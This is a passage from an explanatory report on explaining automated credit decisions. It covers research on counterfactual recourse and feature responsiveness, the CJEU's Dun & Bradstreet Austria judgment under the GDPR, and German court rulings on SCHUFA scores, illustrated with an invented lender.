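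An applicant may need months to follow advice, and the lender may replace its model in the meantime. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) simulated this with the German credit data and a corrected version that a statistician had published in 2019. They trained a model on 900 of the original records and generated advice for the people it turned down. They then trained the same type of model on 900 corrected records and counted how many of the people who had followed the advice the new model would still turn down.

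| Type of model | Closest counterfactual | Feasible action | Causal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4% | 8% | 0% |
| Boosted trees | 24% | 8% | 12.5% |
| Random forest | 37% | 35% | 96% |
| Support vector machine | 0% | 100% | Not tested |

The percentages are the share of the advice that stopped working. The closest counterfactuals came from the 2017 method, and the feasible actions came from Ustun and colleagues' method. No method was reliable for every model, and the causal advice had one of the worst results. The support vector machine, which separates the two outcomes with a boundary, was the least accurate of the four models, so its extreme figures should carry less weight.

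These changes came only from correcting the data. Changes in the population can invalidate more counterfactuals. When the researchers repeated the test with bail records from 1978 and 1980, 98 percent of the closest counterfactuals for a logistic regression no longer led to the desired decision, although the model was about 95 percent accurate in both years.

Advice to make the smallest sufficient change is the most likely to stop working, because it leaves the applicant only just above the cut-off. Suppose the invented lender raises its cut-off from 650 to 670. An applicant who has removed the missed payment and the high debt scores 660 and now fails, while one who has also built up a long history scores 700 and still passes.

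Rawal and colleagues prove a general version of this for small random shifts in a model. For a linear model whose boundary moves a distance δ against applicants, they estimate that a share 1 − e^(−ρδ) of the advice fails, where ρ is larger when the suggested records lie closer to the boundary. About 10 percent fails when ρδ is 0.1, and about 63 percent when it is 1. The formula assumes that the records thin out at a steady rate away from the boundary, so it is only a rough guide for real lenders.

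*Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) proposes searching for changes that would still work if the model shifted. This usually means asking more of the applicant. Wachter and colleagues suggested treating a counterfactual as a legally binding promise, so that a lender would have to approve anyone who made the recommended changes, even if its model had since changed. That seems fairer, because the lender decides when to retrain, though the promise would probably need an expiry date.

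### How often the named factors could change the outcome

A list of principal reasons comes with no such promise, but applicants may still read it as advice. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) measured how often that would mislead them. A factor's responsiveness is the share of feasible changes to it that would get the person approved, counting any automatic effects on other factors. In their example, a 24-year-old with three existing loans could reduce the number to two, one or none. The model would approve the application with two or none but not with one, so the number of loans has a responsiveness of 2/3. Age has a responsiveness of zero because the applicant cannot change it.

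The researchers trained models on three lending data sets and worked out what each refused applicant could do. They used SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, to name the top four factors for each person, as a refusal notice might. The table gives percentages of refused applicants.

| Data and model | No action works | One change is enough | Only combined changes work | SHAP names no responsive factor |
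|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home loans, logistic regression | 22.2% | 41.0% | 36.8% | 77.3% |
| FICO home loans, boosted trees | 53.1% | 25.3% | 21.6% | 82.3% |
| German credit, logistic regression | 7.4% | 74.2% | 18.3% | 100% |
| German credit, boosted trees | 11.8% | 68.2% | 20.0% | 99.1% |
| *Give Me Some Credit*, logistic regression | 15.6% | 72.4% | 12.0% | 46.8% |
| *Give Me Some Credit*, boosted trees | 11.5% | 76.0% | 12.5% | 43.3% |

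The last column understates SHAP's performance because it includes applicants who have no responsive factor. With the logistic regression on the FICO data, 41 percent of refused applicants had at least one, and SHAP identified one for 22.7 percent, or just over half of those who had one. On the German data, nearly three-quarters of refused applicants had a responsive factor, but SHAP did not identify one for any of them. LIME, the local surrogate method, did worse than SHAP on the FICO data, identifying a responsive factor for only 7.3 percent of refused applicants with the logistic regression.

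Leaving out factors that nobody can change, such as age, made only a modest difference on the FICO data. For the logistic regression, the share of SHAP lists with no responsive factor fell from 77.3 to 70.3 percent.

The measure also changes only one factor at a time, so every factor has a responsiveness of zero for the invented lender's applicant. Cheon and colleagues recognise this and suggest warning such applicants that they need to change several factors together.

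American rules let a notice name a factor without saying how much or in which direction to change it, so even a responsive factor may be poor advice. In a further test on *Give Me Some Credit*, one applicant was using 99 percent of their available credit. Cutting this to 66 percent would have got the loan, but cutting it to 55 percent would not, while anything below about 50 percent would. Another applicant, with a monthly income of $4,100, could qualify by changing income alone only if they earned at least $581 less.

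Barocas and colleagues thought it unrealistic that a real credit model would learn to reward a lower income, or that anyone would allow it to. The model in this test was experimental, but it was built with ordinary software and public data. Fewer than 7 percent of the explanations named even one factor that affected the decision in the direction people would expect and continued to do so beyond some threshold.

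### Applicants for whom no action works

More than half of the people the boosted trees refused on the FICO data could do nothing to reverse the decision. This is a minimum, because the researchers ruled out only changes that were impossible for anyone, and a real applicant may also be unable to earn more or find a guarantor. The lender's choice of model had a large effect, since the share on the same data was 22 percent with the logistic regression.

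Such refusals can arise without anyone intending them. In an example from Cheon and colleagues, a lender considers only whether applicants are 60 or over and whether they have at least $60,000 in savings. In its data, 10 of the 40 older people with that much in savings repaid their loans, as did 10 of the 30 with less. The lender's most accurate rule is therefore to turn down everyone aged 60 or over. Older applicants cannot get the loan by saving more, and this includes the 20 who would have repaid it.

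Checking the people already on file can miss this problem, because the next applicant may be unlike any of them. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) instead look for ranges of factors within which nobody has recourse. If the invented lender counted any missed payment, however old, one such region would consist of everyone who had ever missed a payment.

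Their method searches for the largest such region and proves that it contains no exceptions. To show that no action works, the software uses Farkas' lemma, finding a way to add up the constraints that produces a contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1. The method needs the model and a description of who might apply, but no customer records, so an outside auditor could use it before a lender made its first decision. The main restriction is that the model must be linear.

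*Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for any model that an investigator can query. The software generates random feasible changes to a person's record and counts how many would lead to approval. The investigator must test at least 299 changes, and all of them must fail, to conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of feasible changes work. The investigator can then relax the constraints on those changes one at a time to find which one prevents approval.

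This test cannot prove that no action works, because one feasible change in a thousand might succeed, and one is enough for the applicant. But for a complex model, it gives a regulator a practical way to find people whose chances are very poor without seeing the code.

Lenders still have to decide what to send applicants with no recourse. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun suggest withholding the usual explanation and alerting the developers or a regulator. The alert is a good idea, but a lender in the United States cannot legally withhold the principal reasons for its decision. These applicants may also need the reasons most, because their best ground for a complaint may be that the decisive factor was one nobody can change.

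### Correcting, contesting and improving

For the same reason, lenders should not adopt Cheon, Friedler and Ustun's proposal to replace feature importance with responsiveness scores in refusal notices. In the example of the invented lender, a list based on those scores would omit the missed payment, even if it was recorded in error and the applicant could dispute it.

Feature importance is also the better starting point for contesting a decision, because a counterfactual can leave out race even when the decision depended on it. Barocas and colleagues add that searching for the easiest changes may persuade applicants that they had control over the outcome. Evidence that no feasible action would change the decision can strengthen a complaint, but it does not by itself show that the lender broke the law.

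Counterfactuals are the best basis for improving the result of a later application, but they must include amounts, dates and side effects as well as being limited to things the applicant can change. The hypothetical lender could tell its applicant to bring the debt ratio below the limit, miss no more payments and reapply once the earlier missed payment is a year old. It would also have to promise to apply today's cut-off when the applicant returns.

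## Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what European law requires an explanation to contain

American credit law requires lenders to name specific reasons for a refusal, but the main European rule is vaguer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, explained what that phrase means in a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month.

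### One customer with two credit scores

A mobile phone company in Austria turned down a customer, identified in court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold anything it had not already told her.

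The company had sent her little more than a score and a statement that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. According to the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), this score suggested that her credit was very good, so it can hardly have been the one that lost her the contract.

"Equal weighting" is a claim about feature importance, and a poor one even when true. At the invented lender, the missed payment and the high debt ratio count equally, but an applicant who knew only this would not know how much they counted, or that the decision would change only if both were gone.

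Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had broken the GDPR, because CK could not tell from its answer how it had arrived at her score. The agency sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough.

CK challenged the city's decision, and the Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to tell her. The expert said it had to disclose at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also said the agency should list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR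 required these disclosures.

### Articles 15 and 22, and when a score is a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company relying on a contract or on consent must at least let the person get a human involved, give their view and contest the decision.

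Article 15 gives people access to information that an organisation holds about them. Under paragraph 1(h), they can find out on request whether there has been an automated decision of the kind described in Article 22, and obtain meaningful information about its logic, significance and expected consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide the same information without being asked.

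Credit agencies used to argue that they only calculated scores and that the bank or phone company made the decision. The CJEU rejected this argument in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The ruling was the court's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law. The court held that an automatically generated credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

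The Court of Justice wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, only the lender would have to explain it, and the lender usually doesn't know how the credit agency calculated the score. The agency does know, but would not have had to explain it.

### Does the GDPR contain a right to explanation?

Scholars had argued about this since before the regulation took effect. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that it would create a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that it would not. The only mention of an explanation of "the decision reached" is in recital 71, part of the regulation's non-binding introduction. In their view, the articles required only a general description of the system, which a company could write before making a decision about anyone. Wachter and Mittelstadt soon published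 a proposal for counterfactual explanations, partly in response to this gap.

Others found the right in the articles. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles thought the dispute was badly framed because the various rights together required explanations in practice. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) recounts that Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé argued for a right to "legibility". Huang and Grote cite scholars who derived a right to explanation from the right to contest, since it is hard to contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

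The CJEU reasoned similarly. It held that the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h) is to let people exercise their Article 22 rights to express their view and contest the decision, which they cannot fully do without understanding the reasons for it. The article therefore gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of the decision-making mechanism and its result. The court based this right on the binding article and used the recital to support its reading.

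The judgment settles whether the right exists, at least for decisions covered by Article 22, but many decisions fall outside that article. *Strengthening legal protection* notes a long-standing doubt about decisions that are largely but not "solely" automated, such as those in which an employee approves the computer's recommendation. The judgment also does not guarantee that explanations will help. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale pointed out in 2017 that an accurate account of a decision is of little use to someone who cannot use it to contest or correct anything.

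### What the judgment requires

The CJEU first examined the word "meaningful" in the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words closer to "useful", the Romanian version uses "relevant", and the English and German terms can suggest that the information is both intelligible and valuable. The court treated these meanings as complementary and concluded that a company must explain, in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain a particular result.

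People must also be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. The authentic German text of the judgment adds that they must be able to understand how the company used them, as a translation on the Swiss legal website datenrecht.ch shows. The English translation of the judgment leaves this out, although the court's English press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), includes it. The omission matters because a company could satisfy the English version with a bare list of factors.

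The judges ruled that a company cannot simply send a complex mathematical formula or describe every step of the process, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. For a model made of several hundred decision trees, a complete list of steps would contain thousands of accurate comparisons, but almost nobody could use them to work out why they had failed the credit check. The complexity of a model does not excuse the company from explaining it, a position the CFPB also took in its withdrawn circulars.

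The word "complex" leaves room for simple rules. Sending the invented lender's short formula to the applicant would be an excellent explanation.

Langenbucher and Bauer object in *Explaining Credit Scores* that consumers are not the only possible readers. Experts could make a formula intelligible, or use it to audit the model and support a lawsuit, but only if they receive it. The criticism is fair, although the judgment does not forbid a company to send its formula together with a plain explanation.

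The table sorts what the judges discussed by whether they required it and by the kind of information it involves.

| Content | Required? | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure and principles actually applied | Yes | A description of the model at work, which could draw on any of the three kinds |
| Which personal data the company used | Yes | A list of factors, without ranks |
| How the company used them | Yes, in the German text | Feature importance or local effects |
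| How far a variation in the data would have changed the result | No, an example | Local effects or a counterfactual |
| Why CK's two scores differed | Yes, if the Vienna court confirms that they did | A comparison of two results |
| The personal data themselves | Yes, under the opening words of Article 15(1) | The stored record |

The comparison of CK's scores resembles Doshi-Velez and Kortz's question about why similar cases had different outcomes, except that both scores are for the same woman.

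The judgment gives feature importance less prominence than one might expect. Langenbucher and Bauer note that the Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, had wanted companies to describe their criteria "and their weighting". The judges did not repeat the reference to weighting. A company could perhaps explain how it used each factor without ranking them, though it would be hard to avoid giving some idea of which counted most.

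### Whether the court asked for counterfactuals

In paragraph 62, the judges wrote that the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficient to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. Commentators disagree about how much importance to give this sentence. Langenbucher and Bauer treat it as the judges' proposed solution and paraphrase it as a holding that such information "will be transparent enough".

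The text is more tentative, since "could" leaves the choice to the national court and "inter alia" implies that other explanations may also do. The formal ruling at the end of the judgment does not mention variations. The CJEU's press releases also differ, as a statement about variations could be "appropriate" in the English version and could be enough in the German one. The sentence is best read as an example of an acceptable explanation, which a company may use if the national court or authority agrees.

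It is also unclear whether the example describes local effects or a counterfactual. If the "result" is the score, any change in the score is a different result, and the company would be reporting local effects. If the result is the refusal, the company would have to identify a variation large enough to reverse it, which is a counterfactual. Langenbucher and Bauer assume counterfactuals, and give the case of a customer who would have got the contract with one fewer credit card.

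A credit agency may be unable to tell an applicant what would have changed the lender's decision. Suppose the invented lender bought its scores from an agency and applied the cut-off of 650 itself. The agency could tell the refused applicant that a long credit history would have raised the score from 560 to 600, and that the score would have been 660 with no missed payment and no high debts. Only the lender could say that 660 would have been enough for approval.

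Langenbucher and Bauer warn that if a company sends only its most flattering counterfactual, nobody without access to the model can easily tell. They propose that a neutral body, probably a regulator, examine the model and produce standardised explanations itself.

The judgment does little to address this concern. The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation, since an explanation of some other procedure would not comply. But the Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to verify the agency's account, and the judges answered only that she could check her personal data. They did not adopt the expert's idea of a list of comparable scores. CK found the discrepancy in her own case only because her score was so implausible.

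### Who weighs the trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that access would reveal a business or trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a country cannot decide the outcome in advance. The GDPR protects trade secrets, but under recital 63 this protection should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information".

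The procedure that the judges laid down has three steps:

1. The company gives the information it considers secret to the data protection authority or the court, not to the customer.
2. The authority or court checks the claim and weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.
3. It decides whether the customer gets all of the information, part of it or none of the protected part.

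The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's personal data, as the expert's list of scores might have done. Staff at data protection authorities have a duty of professional secrecy, and EU law allows courts to limit who sees trade secrets in certain proceedings.

In Europe a company can keep its formula from the customer, but it can't decide alone whether the formula is secret. Eric Loomis had no such safeguard in Wisconsin, where neither he nor the judges saw how COMPAS weighted his answers.

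Many disputes may never reach this stage. Langenbucher and Bauer argue that explaining one person's score rarely reveals the whole model. A proof by Günther and colleagues supports this by showing how little a single counterfactual reveals. However, an explanation that is more useful for checking the model is also likely to expose more of it.

### Austrian decisions since the judgment

Two weeks after the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent a circular to the trade association for credit agencies. It warned agencies to expect a high standard. A general description of credit scoring would probably not be enough, and the answer had to concern the individual case. The authority wrote that agencies "could" also state the effect of variations in the data, so it too read paragraph 62 as optional. Agencies that failed to answer properly risked a fine.

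In September 2025 the Datenschutzbehörde applied this standard to KSV1870, an Austrian credit agency. A customer had used a service company to apply for an electricity and gas contract in October 2023. Within a minute, he received a welcome email and then another rejecting him because of his credit score. He said the score was 403, on a scale where higher means riskier. A later letter from the energy company suggested that it automatically refused anyone with a score of 400 or more.

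KSV1870 had told him which variables might go into the score and that each could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The authority pointed out that these are the only possible effects, so this explained nothing. KSV1870 had also told him that payment problems lower a person's credit standing and that owning property raises it, which is common knowledge.

The authority gave both companies four weeks to provide a proper explanation. It had to cover the following:

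- the specific personal data used and the mathematical and statistical principles behind the score
- the significance of each input and how it influenced the result
- the possible consequences of the score for a contract.

An average person also had to be able to understand the explanation. The significance of each input corresponds to feature importance, and its influence on the result is close to a local effect. The authority criticised KSV1870 for not showing how far a variation in the data would have changed the outcome, but it did not list this separately in the order. Working directly from the CJEU's judgment, the authority thus demanded something closer to a ranked list of factors than to a counterfactual.

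A counterfactual would have been valuable to this customer, because he had apparently missed the cut-off by only four points. KSV1870 had calculated his score of 403, but the energy company had set the limit of 400, so he would have needed information from both.

The authority accepted that the energy company's automated decisions were necessary for entering into contracts under Article 22. The company receives at least 6,000 applications a month, and the authority estimated that checking them by hand would take about 18 full-time employees. KSV1870's scoring was unlawful under the same article because it had neither a contract with the customer nor his consent. The authority prohibited it from calculating scores about him for automated decisions unless he consented. Both companies could appeal, which would normally suspend the orders.

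Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, has since limited who can demand such explanations. In December 2025 it held that a person must actually have been subject to an automated decision with significant effects, and that the possibility of one is not enough. It confirmed this in several rulings in 2026.

In April 2019, a mail-order company looked up a man's credit score. The data protection authority ordered the credit agency to explain the logic behind the score, and the agency appealed. A lower court dismissed the appeal, finding that a bad score could lead such a company to refuse payment by invoice or instalments automatically. On 11 June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the dismissal because the lower court had not established whether the company had made a decision about the man or how any decision had affected him.

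This follows from the wording of Article 15(1)(h), which refers to the decisions in Article 22. It may still be hard on people who suspect that a score has harmed them but cannot prove it, because the agency and its customer hold the evidence. The regional court in Bayreuth, Germany, instead presumed in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) that a company that pays for a score relies heavily on it, unless someone shows otherwise.

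On the same day in June, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof ruled on the statistics that go into a score, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*. A consumer had argued that these were his personal data because the agency had selected them by his age and place of residence. The court held that general economic statistics do not become personal data when an agency uses them to calculate one person's score. It expressly left open whether an agency must disclose them as part of the logic under Article 15(1)(h).

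The CJEU will probably give further guidance. Kellner and Legath (2025), in *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)*, noted another request for the court to interpret Article 22 in a credit-scoring case.

### The Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act

Two newer EU laws contain their own rights to explanation, and neither is limited to solely automated decisions. The table compares them with the GDPR.

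| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 25 May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | 2 December 2027, after a postponement |
| Who explains | Whoever made the automated decision, including a credit agency | The lender | The organisation using the system |
| When | A solely automated decision with significant effects | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision with significant effects that is based on the output of certain high-risk systems |
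| What | "Meaningful information about the logic involved", significance and consequences | A "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including its logic, risks and effects on the decision | The system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision" |

The directive took effect last month through the national laws of the member states. A lender that rejects an application must tell the consumer if the assessment was automated, and the consumer can ask for an explanation, give their view and request a review. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that the directive's wording is similar enough to the GDPR's that the GDPR can guide its interpretation. If courts agree, the CJEU's requirement to explain the procedure and principles actually applied will also cover decisions in which a loan officer takes part.

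However, the duty falls on the lender, so a bank that buys its scores will need the agency's help to fulfil it. CK could not have relied on the directive for an ordinary phone contract, because paying for a continuing service in instalments does not count as credit.

The AI Act classes credit scoring as a high-risk use. The "main elements of the decision" that Article 86 requires to be explained sound much like the principal reasons in an American refusal notice, and so like feature importance. An explanation of the system's "role" would cover how far the human decision-maker relied on the output, which none of the three kinds of information shows. But Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so for loans it may add little to the directive.

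In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of circumstances in which they are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The Austrian energy company would then not have needed to show that checking thousands of applications by hand was unrealistic.

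The same package would narrow the definition of personal data, a change European privacy regulators oppose. PPC Land still described the package as a proposal after the June 2026 rulings. A separate amendment, already in force, postponed parts of the AI Act.

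## The German SCHUFA score: courts specify the calculation and the company publishes its points

The CJEU left national courts to decide what counts as an adequate explanation of a credit score. On 29 April 2025, two months after the CJEU's ruling in an Austrian case, the regional court in Bayreuth, Bavaria, issued an unusually exact order. It required SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, to tell a woman what her score would have been without each item of data used to calculate it.

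SCHUFA holds 943 million records on 67.9 million people and 6 million businesses, and handles about 320,000 enquiries a day, according to PPC Land. At the time, its scores were percentages estimating how likely a person was to pay their debts. SCHUFA refused to reveal the weights, which the Federal Court of Justice had treated as a trade secret in 2014.

### The Bayreuth judgment

The woman had applied to several banks for loans of about €2,500 to €3,000. All of them turned her down, and some mentioned her poor SCHUFA score. The court went through SCHUFA's list of enquiries with her and settled on 19, made between December 2022 and October 2023. SCHUFA had answered several of them with more than one score, because it calculated separate scores for banks and mail-order companies.

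LG Bayreuth ordered SCHUFA to list the stored data it had used for each score and to state, for every item, what the score would have been without it. If leaving out any one of several similar items made no difference, SCHUFA had to leave them out together and give the resulting score.

The woman had also asked for the method of calculation and its parameters. The court thought a formula would be useless to her but useful to outsiders interested in SCHUFA's secrets. It thought scores with one item left out would show her what to avoid in future, and that nobody could use them to rebuild the system. That is probably true of one person's list, but thousands of people who pooled their lists could work out a good deal about an ordinary scorecard. The court also suspected that SCHUFA's real advantage lay more in the many companies that regularly send it data than in its software. SCHUFA had already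 announced that it would answer future requests in a similar way.

The court awarded her €3,000 for being left powerless, without knowing which data counted for or against her or how to behave. She had told the court that she felt like an outcast. The court made the award although it thought the banks would probably have refused her even if SCHUFA had followed the rules. Most of her other claims failed, and she had to pay three-quarters of the costs.

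### Leave-one-out scores for the invented lender

The figure the court asked for is a leave-one-out score. If *f* is the model, *x* the person's record and *x*₋ᵢ the same record without item *i*, the leave-one-out score is *f*(*x*₋ᵢ), and the item's effect is *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₋ᵢ). The invented lender's refused applicant, who scores 560 against a cut-off of 650, would receive these:

| Left out | Score | Effect of the item or items | Above the cut-off? |
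|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 560 | 0 | No |
| High debt ratio | 560 | 0 | No |
| Short history | 600 | −40 | No |
| Missed payment and high debt ratio | 660 | −100 | Yes |

The two items listed with an effect of zero caused the refusal, and the short history had no bearing on it. An applicant who saw only the first three rows would wrongly conclude that the short history was the whole problem.

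The figures are local effects, although the court presented them as a way of stating each item's weight, which sounds like feature importance. They need not add up to the total gap in score. Here they sum to −40, while the gap between the applicant and a problem-free person is −140. Unlike Shapley values, leave-one-out scores measure an item's effect only when it is added last, after any shared deduction has already been made.

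Leave-one-out scores are very good for judging the effect of a mistake. A score calculated without the wrong entry, or better, with the correct one, would have shown Glenn Rodríguez whether the error on his COMPAS form mattered.

### Which items are similar?

The applicant gets the useful fourth row only if a missed payment and a high debt ratio count as similar. The order uses the German word *gleichartig*, "of the same kind", which the judgment does not define. Three missed instalments on one loan are plainly of the same kind. A missed payment and a debt ratio are harder to classify, because one is an event and the other is a calculated figure, and a credit agency would probably list them under different headings.

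The grouping rule's purpose supports the wider reading. The rule exists because items can hide each other's effects, and these two do so completely. The hypothetical lender also treats them as two signs of the same problem. An applicant arguing for the wider reading would have the better case, but she would first have to know that the two items share a deduction, and an explanation based on the narrow reading would not show her that.

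The rule has another gap, because it covers only items that make no difference when left out alone. Suppose the lender took off 100 points for either the missed payment or the high debt alone, and 110 for both. The applicant would score 550. Leaving out either item would give 560, an effect of −10, so the rule would not apply. Leaving out both would give 660, but the applicant would not be shown this effect of −110.

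SCHUFA could narrow this gap by testing every pair of items and reporting the pairs whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Twenty items make only 190 pairs, which a computer can test easily. The test would still miss deductions shared by three or more items.

### What it means to leave an item out

The judgment does not say how SCHUFA should calculate a score "without" an item, and there are at least three ways to do it. The simplest is to remove the problem from the record, so that the model scores the applicant as someone who never missed a payment. Another is to replace the item with values from the general population and average the results. If the lender's eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the two methods give different scores:

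| Left out | Problem removed from the record | Population values, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 560 | 560 |
| High debt ratio | 560 | 560 |
| Short history | 600 | 580 |
| Missed payment and high debt ratio | 660 | 585 |

Replacing both payment problems with population values raises the score by only 25 points, because three-quarters of this population have at least one of the problems. The applicant would not learn from this that a clean record was enough to pass.

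The third way is to train a new model without the factor, but this can make an influential factor look irrelevant. Suppose everyone with a short history is under 25 and everyone else is 25 or older. A model retrained without length of history but with age would subtract the 40 points for being under 25 instead, so the applicant's score would stay at 560.

Retraining does not fit the order, which concerns scores that SCHUFA had already calculated with its existing model and sent to particular banks. Removing the problem from the woman's record fits the court's aim best, since she wanted to know what to avoid, and substituting a random stranger's payment record could not tell her that. But some facts cannot simply be removed. Everybody's credit history has some length, and leaving that field blank might make the model treat the person as a newcomer. SCHUFA would then have to choose a substitute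 value, and the resulting figure would mean little unless SCHUFA disclosed that value.

The order refers to stored items, but models often use factors calculated from several items. If a model uses the age of a person's oldest credit card, and she has one card from 12 years ago and one from last year, leaving out the old card cuts that age from 12 years to one, while leaving out the new card doesn't change it. Both results are correct, but she can't learn from either how much a long credit history affects scores in general.

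### The Wiesbaden ranking

The Administrative Court in Wiesbaden took a different approach on 19 November 2025, in the case that had led to the CJEU's 2023 ruling on SCHUFA. In July 2018 a woman applied to TeamBank for a €5,000 loan. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96 percent, which the bank rated "significantly increased to high risk" on its scale, and the bank refused the loan. She had no negative entries and had met her mortgage commitments.

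A score of 86 percent implies that about one in seven comparable borrowers will not pay as agreed, so it is worse than it looks to anyone used to school marks. SCHUFA had calculated her score with a scorecard designed for this one loan product, which attracts riskier customers than ordinary bank loans. This explained why scores for the product tended to be low, but not why she received her particular score.

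The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse had accepted SCHUFA's answers in 2020, but PPC Land reports that the court disagreed. SCHUFA had to tell the woman it had scored which kinds of data it had used, why they helped to predict repayment and whether information about her neighbourhood had affected her score. It also had to rank the factors from most to least influential, explain how changes to individual items would alter the score, and say why 85.96 percent counted as a high risk.

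SCHUFA did not have to disclose its formula or the groups with which it compared her. According to a summary of the court's press notice in IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), the explanation had to address her own case, not just give abstract or general information. The court let the commissioner choose how to enforce this. It also allowed appeals, including one directly to the Federal Administrative Court.

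The Wiesbaden judges asked for both feature importance and local effects, more than the Bayreuth court did. But a ranking depends on how SCHUFA measures influence. For the invented applicant, leave-one-out scores rank the short history first and the missed payment and high debt joint last. Shapley values calculated against a person with none of these problems reverse this order. An agency could send either list and truthfully describe it as a ranking by influence. The duty to explain the effect of changes reduces this problem only if the agency also describes the effect of making several changes together.

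### Why the appeal courts turned claimants away

Other German courts were much less receptive to claims against credit agencies. On 21 January 2026 the higher regional court in Bamberg (OLG Bamberg) announced that it intended to dismiss an appeal by a different claimant, who had lost in Würzburg. In its order, *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), the court called the appeal obviously hopeless and suggested withdrawing it to save costs.

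At the hearing in Würzburg, the claimant could offer only a vague suspicion that a poor score had cost them a flat. The Bamberg judges said that a landlord may have many other reasons to choose someone else, such as a higher offer of rent. They saw no reason to make the agency disprove the claim, because the agency neither knows nor controls what happens inside another company.

OLG Bamberg held that even someone who had been subject to an automated decision could not demand to see every processing step and the algorithms behind it. It cited the Advocate General's 2023 opinion for this but did not discuss the CJEU's 2025 judgment. The Bayreuth and Wiesbaden courts agreed on this point, since neither ordered SCHUFA to reveal its algorithm. The Bamberg judges did not consider whether the claimant was entitled to a more limited explanation, such as a leave-one-out score.

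They cited five comparable orders that the higher regional courts in Munich and Hamm had issued between July and October 2025. The Bayreuth case differed partly in its facts, because the woman there could match each enquiry to a refused loan, and partly in the law of evidence. The Bayreuth court presumed that banks that pay for scores rely on them, while the appeal courts required claimants to prove it.

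### The Federal Court of Justice on proof and content

The Federal Court of Justice addressed this disagreement on 21 October 2026, in four cases from Dresden. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), a lawyer's summary of one of the cases, describes a man who had received a letter from SCHUFA with a table of the scores it had supplied in the previous year. His estimated chance of paying ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 percent for enquiries from the same bank, and SCHUFA's letter gave no reason for the variation.

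The higher regional court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the criteria that influenced a claimant's score "most strongly" and to explain how meaningful the score was. The federal judges set this order aside and sent the cases back. They found both phrases too vague and held that the Dresden court should have asked whether the score had harmed him. A person is entitled to an explanation only if another company relied heavily on the score in a decision about a contract. A score that SCHUFA calculates only to inform the customer and never sends to anyone else does not qualify.

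But they made this much easier to prove. A claimant only has to show that SCHUFA sent a company a score and that the company, or an affiliate, made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court will then presume that the score was the main reason unless SCHUFA casts doubt on it. The judges expressly rejected the stricter approach of several appeal courts, including those in Munich and Hamm whose orders the Bamberg judges had cited.

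Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, calls this the "lightning and thunder rule". She welcomes it because customers no longer need a bank's internal memos, but she objects to the rest of the ruling. She argues that people should be able to examine a system that may exclude them before it does, and that the court has reduced the right of access to a way to limit damage afterwards. This is a strong objection to the law but a weaker one to the judges, since Austria's supreme administrative court reads the GDPR in the same way.

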